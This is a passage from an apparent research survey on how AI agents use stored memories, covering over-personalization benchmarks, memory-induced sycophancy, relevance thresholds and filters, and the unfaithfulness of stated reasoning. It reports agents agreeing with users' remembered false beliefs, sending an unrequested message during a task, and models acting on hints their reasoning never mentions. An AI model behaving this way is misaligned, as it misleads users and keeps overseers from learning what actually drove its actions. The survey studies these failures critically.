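| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
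| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 26.8 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 47.6 | 22.3 | 40.5 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 23.4 | 41.9 |

Across six models, memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to the score without memory. These figures don't estimate how often over-personalization happens in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions where reviewers had judged a response with memory inappropriate compared with one without it. The irrelevance comparison also favors agents without memory, because they have no personal details to insert. The drop on false facts is more informative, because an agent can get those wrong with or without memory.

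Hu and colleagues report that more sophisticated memory systems tend to over-personalize more. Better recall does not fully explain this. On LoCoMo's questions about past conversations, MemOS scored 77.9 with GPT-4o-mini and RAG scored 48.7, which fits that explanation, but Mem0 scored only 6.1 and still over-personalized more than RAG.

Part of the cause is that the systems delivered memories even for unrelated questions. A relevance threshold might prevent that, but it would let through many of the memories for bait questions, which closely resembled the question. The models also gave each token of memory, on average, more than twice as much attention as each token of the question, though attention weights alone don't show that the memory caused the answer.

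Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answered. Three improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0% but often lowered LoCoMo scores, by up to 8.5%. The other two left LoCoMo scores stable and improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

### Related memories that mislead

*Memory Makes the Difference* separates the effects of different memories by their role. An answer memory contains the answer, a clarifying memory identifies the person or event in question, and an enriching memory adds useful detail. A distracting memory seems relevant but misleads, and an irrelevant one is off-topic. The researchers gave GPT-4o the answer memories, then added one other kind and counted how many scores changed:

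$$\text{improvement rate}=\frac{\text{questions with a better score}}{\text{questions with a different score}}$$

A rate of 0.5 means as many gains as losses. With distracting memories added, the rate for accuracy was 0.42 on one dataset and 0.50 on the other. The rates for respecting constraints that the user had stated or implied earlier were 0.39 and 0.33. With irrelevant memories, the constraint rates were similar (0.38 and 0.36). The paper describes distracting memories as substantially harmful, but the accuracy rates are close to even, and the calculation excludes every question whose score stayed the same. Some rates are also based on very few questions.

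Distracting memories were still usually better than no memory. When GPT-4o received only distracting memories, 86% and 75% of the changes in accuracy were improvements. The questions were about past conversations, so even a misleading excerpt may have supplied some useful context.

### Agreeing with the user against the facts

Remembering a user's belief can also lead an agent to answer a neutral question wrongly. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy. In ordinary sycophancy, the model agrees with a view the user has just stated, whereas with memory, the user may have last stated it months ago.

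In a first test, models answered factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer. One remark was that the user's school had taught that the Great Wall is visible from space. With the remarks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and it gave the suggested wrong answer 52.3% of the time, up from 24.3%. Since only the remark changed, this is good evidence that memory caused the additional errors.

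The main benchmark hides such memories in conversations of about ten turns. Three of its five tasks test whether the agent keeps a memory from deciding the answer:

- *Objective facts*: a user associates Australia with Sydney and later asks for its capital, which is Canberra.
- *Scope*: a user who normally wants the cheapest travel asks about a trip with parents who are tired and have knee pain.
- *Conflict with evidence*: a user likes one AI model because it is familiar, but the evidence favors another for the task.

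The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy, followed by the percentage of answers that wrongly followed the memory.

| What the model received | Objective facts | Scope | Conflict with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 74.3 / 18.7 | – | – |
| The full conversation | 61.7 / 32.7 | 79.0 / 17.0 | 59.7 / 40.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 59.3 / 37.7 | 79.0 / 19.3 | 84.3 / 15.7 |
| A-Mem | 61.1 / 32.0 | 83.0 / 15.0 | 82.6 / 17.4 |
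| Mem0 | 63.4 / 32.5 | 28.0 / 21.0 | 41.7 / 51.0 |
| SuperMemory | 59.3 / 40.0 | 74.3 / 19.0 | 0.7 / 98.0 |

The results for objective facts are the clearest. The model gave the tempting wrong answer 18.7% of the time even without a history, presumably because many of these answers are common mistakes. The full conversation raised that figure by 14 percentage points, and every memory system raised it by about as much or more.

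Over-applying memory doesn't explain all of the low scores elsewhere. On scope tasks with Mem0, the model was right 28% of the time and followed the memory 21% of the time, so about half of its answers were wrong in some other way. The store may have lost details that the model needed. SuperMemory's 98% also needs careful interpretation, because the evidence in this task was in the earlier conversation too. With Qwen3-8B, SuperMemory's search failed to return enough evidence in 97.3% of cases, and a model that sees only the user's preference can't weigh it against evidence.

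A-Mem is a fairer test of the model's judgment because, with Qwen3-8B, it delivered both the memory and the evidence in every conflict task. The model still answered only 25.9% correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82.6% correctly with the same system, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the model.

Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate raised its accuracy on conflict tasks by 31.6% when it had the full conversation. The same instruction lowered its performance on tasks that called for personalization by 13.0 to 21.0% across the settings tested. As with the training methods, discouraging over-use in general led the model to fail to use memories it should have used, much as GPT-4o recalled preferences but did not apply them.

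### Whether proper use is a matter of taste

All these benchmarks assume that each memory has a right amount of influence, but people may reasonably disagree about that amount. One user may enjoy a basketball comparison in an answer about a jogging injury, and another may find it intrusive. Even the labels in the medical example are debatable. MemCalib labels the user's age as bounded support and the partner's age, 24, as something to ignore, but a fertility doctor might well consider both.

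The annotation evidence suggests that people often, but not always, agree on whether memory is used properly. For OP-Bench, two people took the role of the user and compared responses with and without memory. They disagreed on 22.6% of the questions that remained after an initial review, and a senior annotator decided those cases. Their agreement on the rest is hard to explain if proper use is purely a matter of personal preference. But real users might judge differently from annotators playing that role. In the diary study with Luke, for instance, people were more satisfied when a reply showed memory.

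MemCalib's 96.7% agreement is about how much influence a statement had, not how much it should have had, so it doesn't answer the objection. A language model set the ideal levels of influence, and two models reviewed every example. People checked only trial batches of 50, and the researchers started full production once at least 90% of a batch passed. MemCalib reports no test of whether several people would independently choose the same levels.

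Judging whether an agent has misused a memory also depends more on taste in some cases than in others. Canberra is the capital of Australia whatever the user remembers, and an agent that claims to remember a year abroad the user never mentioned has made a factual mistake. It is less clear whether an agent should mention a hobby, or how much a user's usual preference for cheap travel should count on a trip with tired parents. MemSyco-Bench expects a direct or accessible option for that trip, but the preference could still help the agent choose among several such options.

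*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects users' preferences between responses that differ in how they use memory. It then trains a model on those preferences to judge whether and how a memory should shape an answer.

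## Relevance thresholds and what they trade away

Raising the relevance threshold can limit the misuse of memories by delivering fewer of them, but it also excludes some relevant items. The hit rate (the share of relevant items that pass) and the false-alarm rate (the share of irrelevant items that pass) describe this tradeoff.

Suppose 5 items in a store are relevant to a task, and the threshold retrieves 80% of relevant items and 1% of irrelevant ones.

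| Items in the store | Relevant items delivered | Irrelevant items delivered | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | about 10 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 4 | about 100 | 4% |

A 1% false-alarm rate lets through many irrelevant items because it applies to almost everything in the store. To get back to 10 irrelevant items in the larger store, a developer would need a rate of 0.1%, and the higher threshold would probably block some of the four relevant items too. Delivering only the top five items would limit the amount of text, but some of the 100 irrelevant items that passed the threshold could outrank the relevant ones.

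### What survives as a store grows

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, measured this problem for assistants that bring up memories unprompted. For each message from the user, the host program scores every memory and delivers the best one if it reaches the threshold. Their false-alarm rate therefore counts messages rather than items. It is the share of messages with no relevant memory in the store for which the program delivers one anyway. If each irrelevant item passes independently with probability p, the rate for a store of N items is

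$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each irrelevant memory independently has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 8% with 8 memories, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. To keep the chance of at least one passing at 5%, the chance for each memory has to fall from 0.64% with 8 memories to 0.0025% with 2,048.

A threshold that strict also blocks most relevant memories. Suppose the scores of irrelevant memories follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of relevant memories have the same spread around a mean of 3. With 8 memories, the 5% limit puts the threshold at about 2.5, and a relevant memory reaches it about 70% of the time. With 2,048, the threshold is about 4.1, and a relevant memory reaches it about 15% of the time. The threshold rises because the highest of 2,048 irrelevant scores is usually much higher than the highest of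 8, while the relevant memory's score stays the same.

Chen and Wang found a similar decline on LongMemEval. They built stores of 8 to 2,048 user messages in which either one message or none contained the answer to a question. With a fixed cosine threshold, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% in the smallest store to 87% in the largest. They also adjusted the threshold at each store size to keep false alarms at exactly 5%. The table shows the resulting hit rates, meaning how often the program delivered the right message when the store contained it.

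| Memories in the store | Direct questions, cosine | Direct questions, combined score | Indirect messages, cosine | Indirect messages, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 83% | 36% | 63% |
| 128 | 32% | 52% | 13% | 26% |
| 2,048 | 7% | 24% | 5% | 6% |

The combined score adjusts for messages that resemble almost everything in the store and also counts shared words. A direct question asks for the stored fact, while an indirect message comes from an everyday task in which the fact would help, such as planning a picnic when the stored fact is a pollen allergy. Even the combined score was almost useless on indirect messages when the store was at its largest.

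The threshold was a bigger problem than ranking. With direct questions and 2,048 memories, cosine similarity ranked the right memory first in 44% of the stores that contained it. Under the 5% limit, it delivered that memory in only 7 to 10% of them, depending on the embedding model. The same threshold applies to every message, and the right memory for one message often scores lower than the best irrelevant memory for another.

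Chen and Wang also propose a gate that sets its threshold by scoring up to 199 other messages against the same store. At the 5% setting, the gate delivers a memory only if at most nine of the 199 have a best score at least as high as the current message's. With 2,048 memories, its hit rate was 8% at the 1% setting, 22% at 5% and 28% at 10%.

In a more realistic test, the researchers added messages in the order the user had sent them and used the user's own earlier messages for comparison. The gate delivered a memory at 6 to 8% of session openings once the store held about 20 messages. A fixed cosine threshold delivered one at 87% of openings when the store held about 2,000. But after the last session, the gate found the right memory for only 20% of direct questions and 2% of indirect messages.

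Better judgment about each memory raises these figures without removing the decline. Qwen2.5-14B, which could reject all of the five most similar memories, found 28% of the relevant ones in the largest stores with 4% false alarms, but its false-alarm rate had also risen with store size. Chen and Wang prove a limit that applies to every gate, including a language model that reads the whole store:

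$$\text{hit rate} \;\le\; \alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\chi^2}{N}}$$

Here α is the false-alarm rate, and χ² measures how much one relevant memory differs from one irrelevant memory in the gate's input. If χ² is 100 and α is 5%, the hit rate is at most 27% in a store of 100 memories and at most 7% in a store of 10,000.

The proof assumes that the memories are independent and that only one is relevant, with each equally likely to be that one. Real stores can be easier. When the researchers included every message relevant to the answer, their gate's hit rate at 2,048 memories rose from 22% to 29%. If the relevant memory were always among the latest 100 of 10,000, the limit would be the same as for a store of 100.

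### A stricter threshold on WebArena

These hit rates measure whether notes reach the agent, and an agent may do no better when a stricter threshold removes irrelevant ones. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested this on all 684 WebArena tasks by raising the relevance threshold for the system-generated notes described earlier. The table shows the change in success rate relative to no memory, in percentage points.

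| Model | Every retrieved note | Only notes above the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.9 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | −1.7 |

The difference is about three tasks for the smaller model, which is too few to mean much, and about 23 for the larger one. If the threshold only withheld notes, and each agent without a note repeated its no-memory run, the blocked notes would have helped on about 23 more tasks than they harmed, which would make the threshold a poor filter. But the system generated its notes during the experiment, so filtering may also have changed which notes were available later.

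The researchers think this happens because a well-written note can still harm a particular model at a particular point in a task. A relevance score compares the note with the task but doesn't account for the model or the point it has reached. The result shows that a stricter threshold can remove the benefit of memory along with the irrelevant notes. It comes from one filter and two related models, so it doesn't show that thresholds generally fail.

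### Similar text and useful text

A memory can be on the right topic and still add nothing, or describe a preference the user has since changed. In an example from *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a recommendation and similarity search returns their general reflections on creativity, although the useful memory is of their recent shift towards nature recording.

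Their alternative is to measure how much a memory changes a model's belief in the correct answer. For question q, correct answer a and memory c, the score is

$$\text{Sal}_a(c)=\log p(a\mid q,c)-\log p(a\mid q)$$

Suppose a user with a nut allergy asks which flour to buy for her own macarons, and the correct answer is a nut-free flour. Without memory, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.10. With the allergy in context, the probability rises to 0.60, so the score is the log of the ratio, log 6, or about 1.8. Another memory records that she bakes macarons every Christmas. It may resemble the question more closely, but it raises the probability only to 0.11, for a score of about 0.1. A threshold of 1 would keep the allergy and drop the Christmas baking.

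Calculating this score requires the correct answer, which a deployed system doesn't have, so Qin and colleagues use it to label training examples. Once deployed, their system first selects 10 or 20 past messages by how much each one raises the probability of the question. This is again a kind of relatedness, since the Christmas memory also makes a question about macarons more likely. A model trained on the labels then decides whether to use memory at all and, if so, picks up to five of the selected messages.

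To test the belief-based labels, the researchers trained the same system on labels from cosine similarity. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 84.9% with the belief-based labels and 82.6% with the similarity-based ones. Most of that gain came from a benchmark that requires inferring preferences the user never stated, where the system got 150 of 194 answers right with the belief-based labels and 133 with the similarity-based ones. On a benchmark of explicitly stated facts, the similarity-based labels did slightly better.

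The full system also scored 19 points higher than the best existing memory system with the same base model, largely because Qin and colleagues had trained the model that writes the answers. When they used an untrained model, average accuracy was 66.1% if they chose messages by the belief score, with the correct answers available, and 62.4% if they chose by cosine similarity.

The experiments provide little evidence about false alarms, in which the system retrieves memory for a question that doesn't need it. Qin and colleagues set each threshold so that at least 95% of validation questions had one or more messages above it, with a median of 5 to 15 messages. They also removed questions for which no message supplied usable evidence before dividing the data into training and test sets, so nearly all the test questions needed memory.

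### Gates on scope and age

A host program can also filter memories by facts other than their meaning, such as scope and date. In the online shop, a reviewer's rule about export files may apply to only one folder, and a note about the database may have expired when the team replaced it. If the program can exclude items that don't apply before it compares any text, fewer irrelevant memories can rank above the relevant note, and the limit on the hit rate is less severe. This works only if the recorded scope and dates are right. If a rule's recorded scope is too narrow, the program will never retrieve it for some of the tasks it applies to.

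*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests a gate of this kind on 60 coding tasks. Each task takes three sessions, and the last depends on information from an earlier session that the agent could not guess. Typically, a reviewer says that future exports from one module must use a specific marker, and the agent passes the third session's tests only if it reproduces that marker exactly.

The gate rejects a memory outright if it applies to another repository, file or part of the code, has expired, has a newer replacement, or exceeds a limit on risk or staleness. It ranks the rest by a score of this form:

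$$\text{score}(q,m)=B(q,m)-\lambda_1 s_m-\lambda_2 r_m-\lambda_3\log(1+\Delta t_m)-\lambda_4\,o(q,m)$$

B combines embedding similarity with matches between the memory and the task, such as shared files, and with ratings such as confidence. The penalties are for staleness (s), risk (r), age (Δt) and a scope that doesn't fit the task (o). The logarithm makes the age penalty grow slowly. If Δt is in days, a 100-day-old memory loses about 4.6λ₃ and a one-day-old memory loses about 0.7λ₃.

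The system passed 80 of 180 runs with the gate and 72 without the outright rejections. Removing only the step that marks old memories as stale gave 79 passes. Singh presents these comparisons as descriptive, and a gap of eight runs could easily be due to chance. A fuller version of the system, which also stored the raw text of earlier events, passed 95 runs. A much simpler store of that text passed 89, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.52).

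Singh planned three more comparisons but did not run them. One would have ranked memories by similarity alone, one would have ignored scope, and one would have ignored expiry dates. Without them, we can't attribute the eight-run gap to any particular check. The benchmark also recorded no harmful memories under any condition, so it can't show that the gate prevents harm. It may have recorded none partly because each store covers only the earlier sessions of a single task, which leaves a gate little to filter out.

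### Gates on timing

A relevant memory can also arrive when nobody can use it. Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, describes eight months spent developing a codebase of about 633,000 lines almost entirely through Claude Code. Early in the project, Claude Code proposed building a subsystem that already existed in three sessions in a row, even though the subsystem's design documents were in the context window each time. Helwig later added warnings that identify existing subsystems, outdated claims or past decisions.

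The warning about outdated claims initially appeared on roughly four in five of the prompts that asked the agent to build, investigate or decide something. Helwig argues that people, and plausibly agents, learn to skim past a warning that is only sometimes useful. (The four-in-five figure comes from a log that did not preserve the number of prompts behind it.)

His system now searches for warnings only on prompts that ask for one of those three kinds of work. It then requires the prompt and the stored item to share enough rare words. It weights each shared word by its inverse document frequency, which in its standard form is the logarithm of the number of items divided by the number that contain the word. In a store of 10,000 items, a word that appears in 10 of them has a weight of 6.9, and one that appears in half of them has 0.7. Common words therefore can't trigger a warning on their own.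 The system also limits how often a warning can repeat within a session.

Over ten days, 14 of 68 prompts asked for relevant kinds of work, and the system delivered warnings on three of them. Helwig judged all three warnings relevant. He also reports no false alarms on the other 54 prompts, but the system runs no search on those, so it could not have raised any. Two of the warnings appeared on automatic messages about completed background work, where neither the developer nor the agent had a decision to make. Helwig has since excluded such messages.

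These figures cover one project, with no comparison period and no independent judge of relevance. They also don't count missed warnings. On the 11 prompts where the system searched and delivered nothing, the gate may have blocked something useful, or there may have been nothing useful to deliver. Helwig has registered a plan to turn the warnings off for 14 days while the system keeps recording when it would have delivered one. This would show whether the agent starts rebuilding existing subsystems again.

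In *REM*, Chen and colleagues give the agent a summary of a related bug fix, about 270 tokens long, at the start of each task. They hold back a longer record of the actual edits until the agent's work first fails a test or check. The record then appears for one turn before the host program removes it. The table compares this policy with others over three runs of 99 tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version includes the same summary.

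| When the agent gets the record of edits | Runs that receive it | Success | p-value against *REM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 26.9% | 0.82 |
| At its first edit to the source code | 100% | 25.3% | 0.17 |
| After its first failure, until the end | 56% | 24.9% | 0.08 |
| After its first failure, for one turn (*REM*) | 58% | 27.6% | – |

With no memory, not even the summary, the agent solved 24.9% of tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. *REM* solved two more tasks out of 297 than the version that never showed the record, so the record seems to add little. The larger gaps suggest that showing it too early or for too long may do harm. Waiting for a failure before showing the record also used about 12% fewer tokens per task, weighted by price, than showing it at the first edit.

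The compliance-trap study suggests why later delivery might help. At the first step, the web agents could match little of a helpful note to the page, with an average match score of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the note arrived partway through the task, the score was 0.47 to 0.54, because the agent had often reached the page the note described.

The study also calculated how well an agent would do if someone could pick the best delivery schedule for each task in advance. Qwen3.5-9B would complete 46.6% of the tasks, compared with 37.0% when a helpful note was always present and 31.5% with no memory. The 46.6% figure is an upper limit, not a realistic target, because choosing the best of several runs after seeing the results also benefits from luck.

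### Whether a threshold reduces over-applying

A threshold determines only whether a memory reaches the model, and over-applying, or giving a memory too much influence, happens after that. None of the studies in this section both varies a threshold and measures over-applying directly. Chen and Wang vary the false-alarm limit but measure what the gate delivers. The WebArena check changed the threshold but measured task success. Singh reports an overall rate of 16.7% for using memories beyond their scope, but did not run the version of the gate that ignores scope.

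Fewer false alarms could reduce over-applying by giving the model fewer memories to misuse, but how much they help depends on which memories still pass. Chen and Wang had one person and two language models judge whether the delivered memory was useful in 206 false alarms from an earlier version of their gate. In stores of 512 or more memories, 53 to 67% of these memories were on the same topic as the message but not useful, and another 5 to 12% were helpful after all. A similarity gate is least able to exclude memories on the right topic, which are also the ones a model could most plausibly work into an answer. By comparison, the notes for unrelated tasks on WebArena had little effect on success.

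A similarity gate also can't distinguish memories that still apply from those that don't. Chen and Wang tested this on TriggerBench, whose conversations contain a constraint and end with a request that looks harmless but should be affected by it. When they removed the constraint from the memory store, one gate delivered some other memory in about 4% of cases. When the constraint remained but had been settled or no longer applied, the gate delivered a memory in 14 to 17% of cases.

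A threshold can only deliver a memory or withhold it. When it's unclear who will eat the macarons, the model should mention the user's nut allergy without changing the whole recipe, and a threshold can't ensure that. The model can mention the allergy only if it's in context, and the threshold can't then stop the model from changing the whole recipe. "A macaron recipe for my sister" and "a macaron recipe for my sister and me" would also get almost the same similarity score against the allergy. A threshold high enough to keep the allergy out of the first request would probably keep it out of the second, where the user needs it.

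## When agents explicitly weigh or skip a memory

A threshold determines what an agent reads, but some agents also comment on what they read. Suppose the shop's agent receives the time-zone note while fixing the revenue report. It might write that the note is about the daily sales page and doesn't apply, or it might search the payment code without mentioning the note. It might also write that the note doesn't apply but then open the date function, which it would not have opened without reading the note.

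| | Acts as it would have without the note | Acts differently |
|---|---|---|
| Says the note doesn't apply | Stated rejection | Dismissed but still influential |
| Says nothing about the note | Silent rejection | Silent influence |

The trajectory shows which row a run belongs to, but not which column.

### Judging memories before the agent sees them

One way to make rejection effective is to judge a memory before the agent receives it. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that does this, called Selective Experience Use. After the memory system runs its search, DeepSeek-V4-Flash compares all the results with the current task in a single call. It then keeps the results unchanged, replaces them with a short summary, or drops them. The prompt describes the memory as "untrusted data" and instructs the model not to keep it just because it doesn't conflict with the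 task. The model judges the results as a whole and gives no reasons.

A dropped bundle can't influence the agent, but a summary still can.

The benchmark measures how experience changes an agent's performance on one recurring task, the probe. The agent attempts the probe with an empty store, completes five tasks chosen because they help with it, and attempts it again. It then works through 100 more tasks, repeating the probe after every 6 to 12. In a mostly helpful history, 70% of these 100 tasks tend to improve performance on the probe, while in a mostly harmful one, 70% tend to worsen it. The tasks involve writing code (BigCodeBench) or using tools over several turns (WildToolBench).

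The table shows average success over all tasks, in percentage points, first for the mostly helpful history, then for the mostly harmful one. AWM extracts workflows from past runs, AutoSkill writes skills, and HippoRAG-v2 retrieves past records.

| Benchmark | Memory system | Effect of memory without the filter | Further change with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | HippoRAG-v2 | +0.3 / +0.2 | +1.8 / +1.7 |
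| BigCodeBench | AWM | −4.6 / −5.7 | +2.9 / +4.8 |
| BigCodeBench | AutoSkill | +3.8 / +3.3 | −2.2 / −3.3 |
| WildToolBench | HippoRAG-v2 | −1.1 / −1.3 | +0.6 / +0.5 |
| WildToolBench | AWM | +0.1 / −0.2 | 0.0 / +0.5 |
| WildToolBench | AutoSkill | −0.4 / −0.3 | +0.6 / −0.1 |

On BigCodeBench, the filter raised success for the memory system that had been lowering it and reduced success for the system that had been raising it most. An indiscriminate filter would produce the same pattern, because an agent that receives less of any memory performs more like an agent with none. HippoRAG-v2 is a partial exception, because it improved with the filter even though its memories had not lowered average success. The comparison is rough because the filter's effect was measured on 20 task sequences and the effect of memory on 50.

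Yang and colleagues emphasize a different result, which is that the filter reduced forgetting in every condition. If p₁ is the score on the first attempt at the probe, p₂ the score after the five helpful tasks, and p₃ to pₙ the later scores, then

$$\text{forgetting}=\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=3}^{n}\max(0,\;p_2-p_i)$$

Measured forgetting can fall because later scores improve or because p₂ drops, which leaves less to forget. For AWM on BigCodeBench with a mostly harmful history, forgetting fell by 13.1 points, but the later scores rose by only 1.7 points relative to the first attempt. The benchmark's other measures imply that p₂ − p₁, the gain from the five helpful tasks, shrank by 12 points. Most of the reduction in forgetting here therefore came from the agent learning less early on. With a mostly helpful history, the same agent's early gain grew by 3 points and forgetting still fell by 5.4,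 so the filter can also preserve what an agent has learned.

Yang and colleagues don't report how often the filter kept, summarized or dropped a bundle, and they didn't test these options separately. Some of the benefit may therefore come from shorter text rather than from rejecting bad memories. Dropping bundles at random at the same rate as the filter would show how much the filter's choices add. All the agents ran on the same model.

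### Asking the agent to check for itself

Alternatively, a system can deliver the memory and let the agent judge whether to use it. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces every block of memories with an instruction to "check whether its condition holds" before using a memory. The prompt also instructs the agent not to treat memories as ground truth or follow one that contradicts what it currently observes. Each memory comes with a description of when it applies and a confidence score. Lessons from failures appear separately as constraints, such as verifying a row's identity before editing a table that someone may have sorted.

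MemGuard raised success by 6.2 to 14.2 points over no memory across four models and four benchmarks (Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, WebArena and Mind2Web). It also beat ReasoningBank, the strongest existing system in the comparison, by 2.4 to 7.9 points. But these results provide little evidence about the effect of the instruction to check, because the researchers gave ReasoningBank the same memory template, presumably including that instruction. The gap between the two systems more likely comes from differences in what they store and retrieve.

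The ablations support this. When MemGuard retrieved memories by meaning alone, without considering their quality or whether they conflicted, success with Qwen-3.5-Plus fell by 4.0 to 8.3 points. If the instruction was still in the prompt, the agent's own checking did not make up for worse retrieval. Other ablations removed the quality check at storage, the maintenance of the store, or the lessons from failures, but none removed the instruction.

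The best evidence on whether agents reject bad memories comes from a small audit of MemGuard, which uses a language model to judge which runs to learn from. The researchers found 60 cases where the model had wrongly approved a run. Later safeguards kept 38 of the resulting records out of active use, and the system retrieved 18 of the other 22. The prompt told the agent to check each retrieved record, but 12 of the 18 still influenced something it did. Six were associated with a failed task. The audit had no comparison group without the instruction to check, so we can't tell whether the instruction reduced the influence of bad records.

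A memory's condition can also seem to be met when it isn't. In a case from *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, a user asked an agent to carry out a request that a friend, Ronald, had texted. Ronald wanted some items ordered and a payment request for the total. The agent did both, then cited a memory about answering contacts who ask for something by text and sent Ronald a confirmation that nobody had asked for. That message made the task fail, because the benchmark allowed no changes in the phone app. The memory was meant for contacts who want information in reply, but its description mentioned only a "text message request from a contact", which fitted Ronald's message.

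The compliance-trap study and MemSyco-Bench isolated the effect of an instruction of this kind. In both, the instruction reduced the harm from misleading memories but also the benefit from useful ones.

Vendors also differ in how much judgment they leave to the agent. Anthropic warns developers that Claude Code may not strictly follow its context files, but the warning doesn't cover when the model should disregard a line. Vercel instructs the agent to prefer the documentation over its training, which makes sense when the framework is newer than the model but would be risky for lessons the agent had written itself.

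### Opening the runs behind a lesson

An agent that doubts a lesson usually can't investigate it, because the memory system provides the lesson without the run it came from. WikiTrace, the memory system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, links each lesson to its run. At the start of a task, the agent receives every lesson, along with when it applies, which run it came from and whether that run succeeded. The agent can also open files containing each run's summary and full trajectory. The prompt includes an instruction to open them when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and again whenever an action fails.

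The researchers tested WikiTrace with an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using eight sets of tasks that included household chores, Minecraft crafting, customer service and phone apps. They compared this agent with one that received the same lessons but could not open the runs. *Regression* is the percentage of runs that failed on tasks the agent had solved in at least two of three earlier runs without memory. *Gain* is the percentage of runs that succeeded on the remaining tasks, shown here relative to running the agent again without memory.

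| | No memory | Lessons only | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Regression (%) | 9.7 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Gain compared with a rerun (points) | – | +27 | +35 |

The 9.7% regression rate without memory comes from rerunning the agent, so it measures how often the agent fails by chance on a task it can usually solve. The lessons alone lowered this rate, and WikiTrace lowered it further. WikiTrace had the highest average score on all eight sets of tasks and cost 1.17 times as much per task as the lessons alone. With another model, GLM-5.3-flash, it scored 1.8 points higher than the lessons alone on three sets.

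*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* attributes the improvement to the agent's access to the original runs. But the agent that had only the lessons was also not told to check them, and its list did not show which run each lesson came from. WikiTrace's prompt also contains several warnings, including one that a model's explanation of a failed run is often wrong. These warnings could make an agent more careful even if it never opened a file.

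The results are consistent with that possibility. On the household, science and crafting tasks, runs in which the WikiTrace agent opened no files still scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the lessons-only agent on the same tasks. However, the prompt told the agent to look something up after a failed action, so the runs without a lookup may be those where little went wrong. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one agent the warnings without the files and another the files without the warnings.

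### What agents do with what they find

The agents opened past runs 508 times on these text-based tasks. Language models read the agents' reasoning and actions and classified what each lookup contributed. The last column shows WikiTrace's lead over the lessons-only agent in the corresponding runs.

| What the opened run contributed | Share of lookups | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A correction to a lesson | 24% | 8.7 |
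| A detail missing from a lesson | 14% | 6.6 |
| A fact that no lesson covered | 4% | 11.8 |
| Agreement with the existing plan | 32% | 5.2 |
| Nothing | 19% | 3.1 |

In these cases, agents come closest to rejecting a memory for good reason when they correct it. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the file of the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and used it. An agent with the same lessons but no run files followed the wrong lesson and failed.

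The lead was larger after corrections, but the corrections may not have caused the difference, because an agent can correct a lesson only when the lesson is wrong, and the lessons-only agent is especially likely to fail on those tasks. The lead was also larger when the agent looked something up because of a problem (10.4 points) than when nothing had gone wrong (3.7 points).

The classification also uses the label "Nothing" both for agents that explained why the old run was irrelevant and for agents that never mentioned it again. The three judges agreed only moderately on the labels (κ = 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

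The researchers examined failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. Wrong lessons, or sound lessons applied outside their scope, accounted for 26 of 62 such failures when the agent had only the lessons and 13 of 46 when it had WikiTrace. Failures where the agent misused a sound and relevant lesson rose from two to six. These counts are small, but the pattern is plausible because checking a lesson's source is more likely to reveal that the lesson is wrong than that the agent has misread it.

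After each run, the agent also listed the lessons that had affected its actions. The agent with WikiTrace listed 19 to 28% fewer lessons than the lessons-only agent when it had opened no past run, and 38 to 57% fewer when it had opened at least one. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* takes this as a sign of more selective use. That may be right, but it assumes the agent can tell which lessons affected it. The paper warns that its labels for failures and lookups describe what the agent's reasoning states, "not what produced the outcome".

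### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Research on reasoning models supports that caution. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers can test it by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes the usual finding that the hint changes how often the model chooses each answer even when the reasoning never mentions it. An agent could likewise act on a note without mentioning it in its reasoning.

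A hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) finds a significant effect of this kind using causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. In the shop, the time-zone note might prompt the agent to write "I should check how dates are handled". That thought could then lead to the edit, although the agent never said where the idea came from.

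The same paper sampled the model's reasoning repeatedly for each question. With more samples, it found many more mentions of a hint attributed to a professor, but hardly any more of hints conveyed by black squares or metadata. Whether a model mentions an influence therefore depends partly on the form of the influence and partly on chance, so a run that omits an influence is weak evidence that another run would omit it too.

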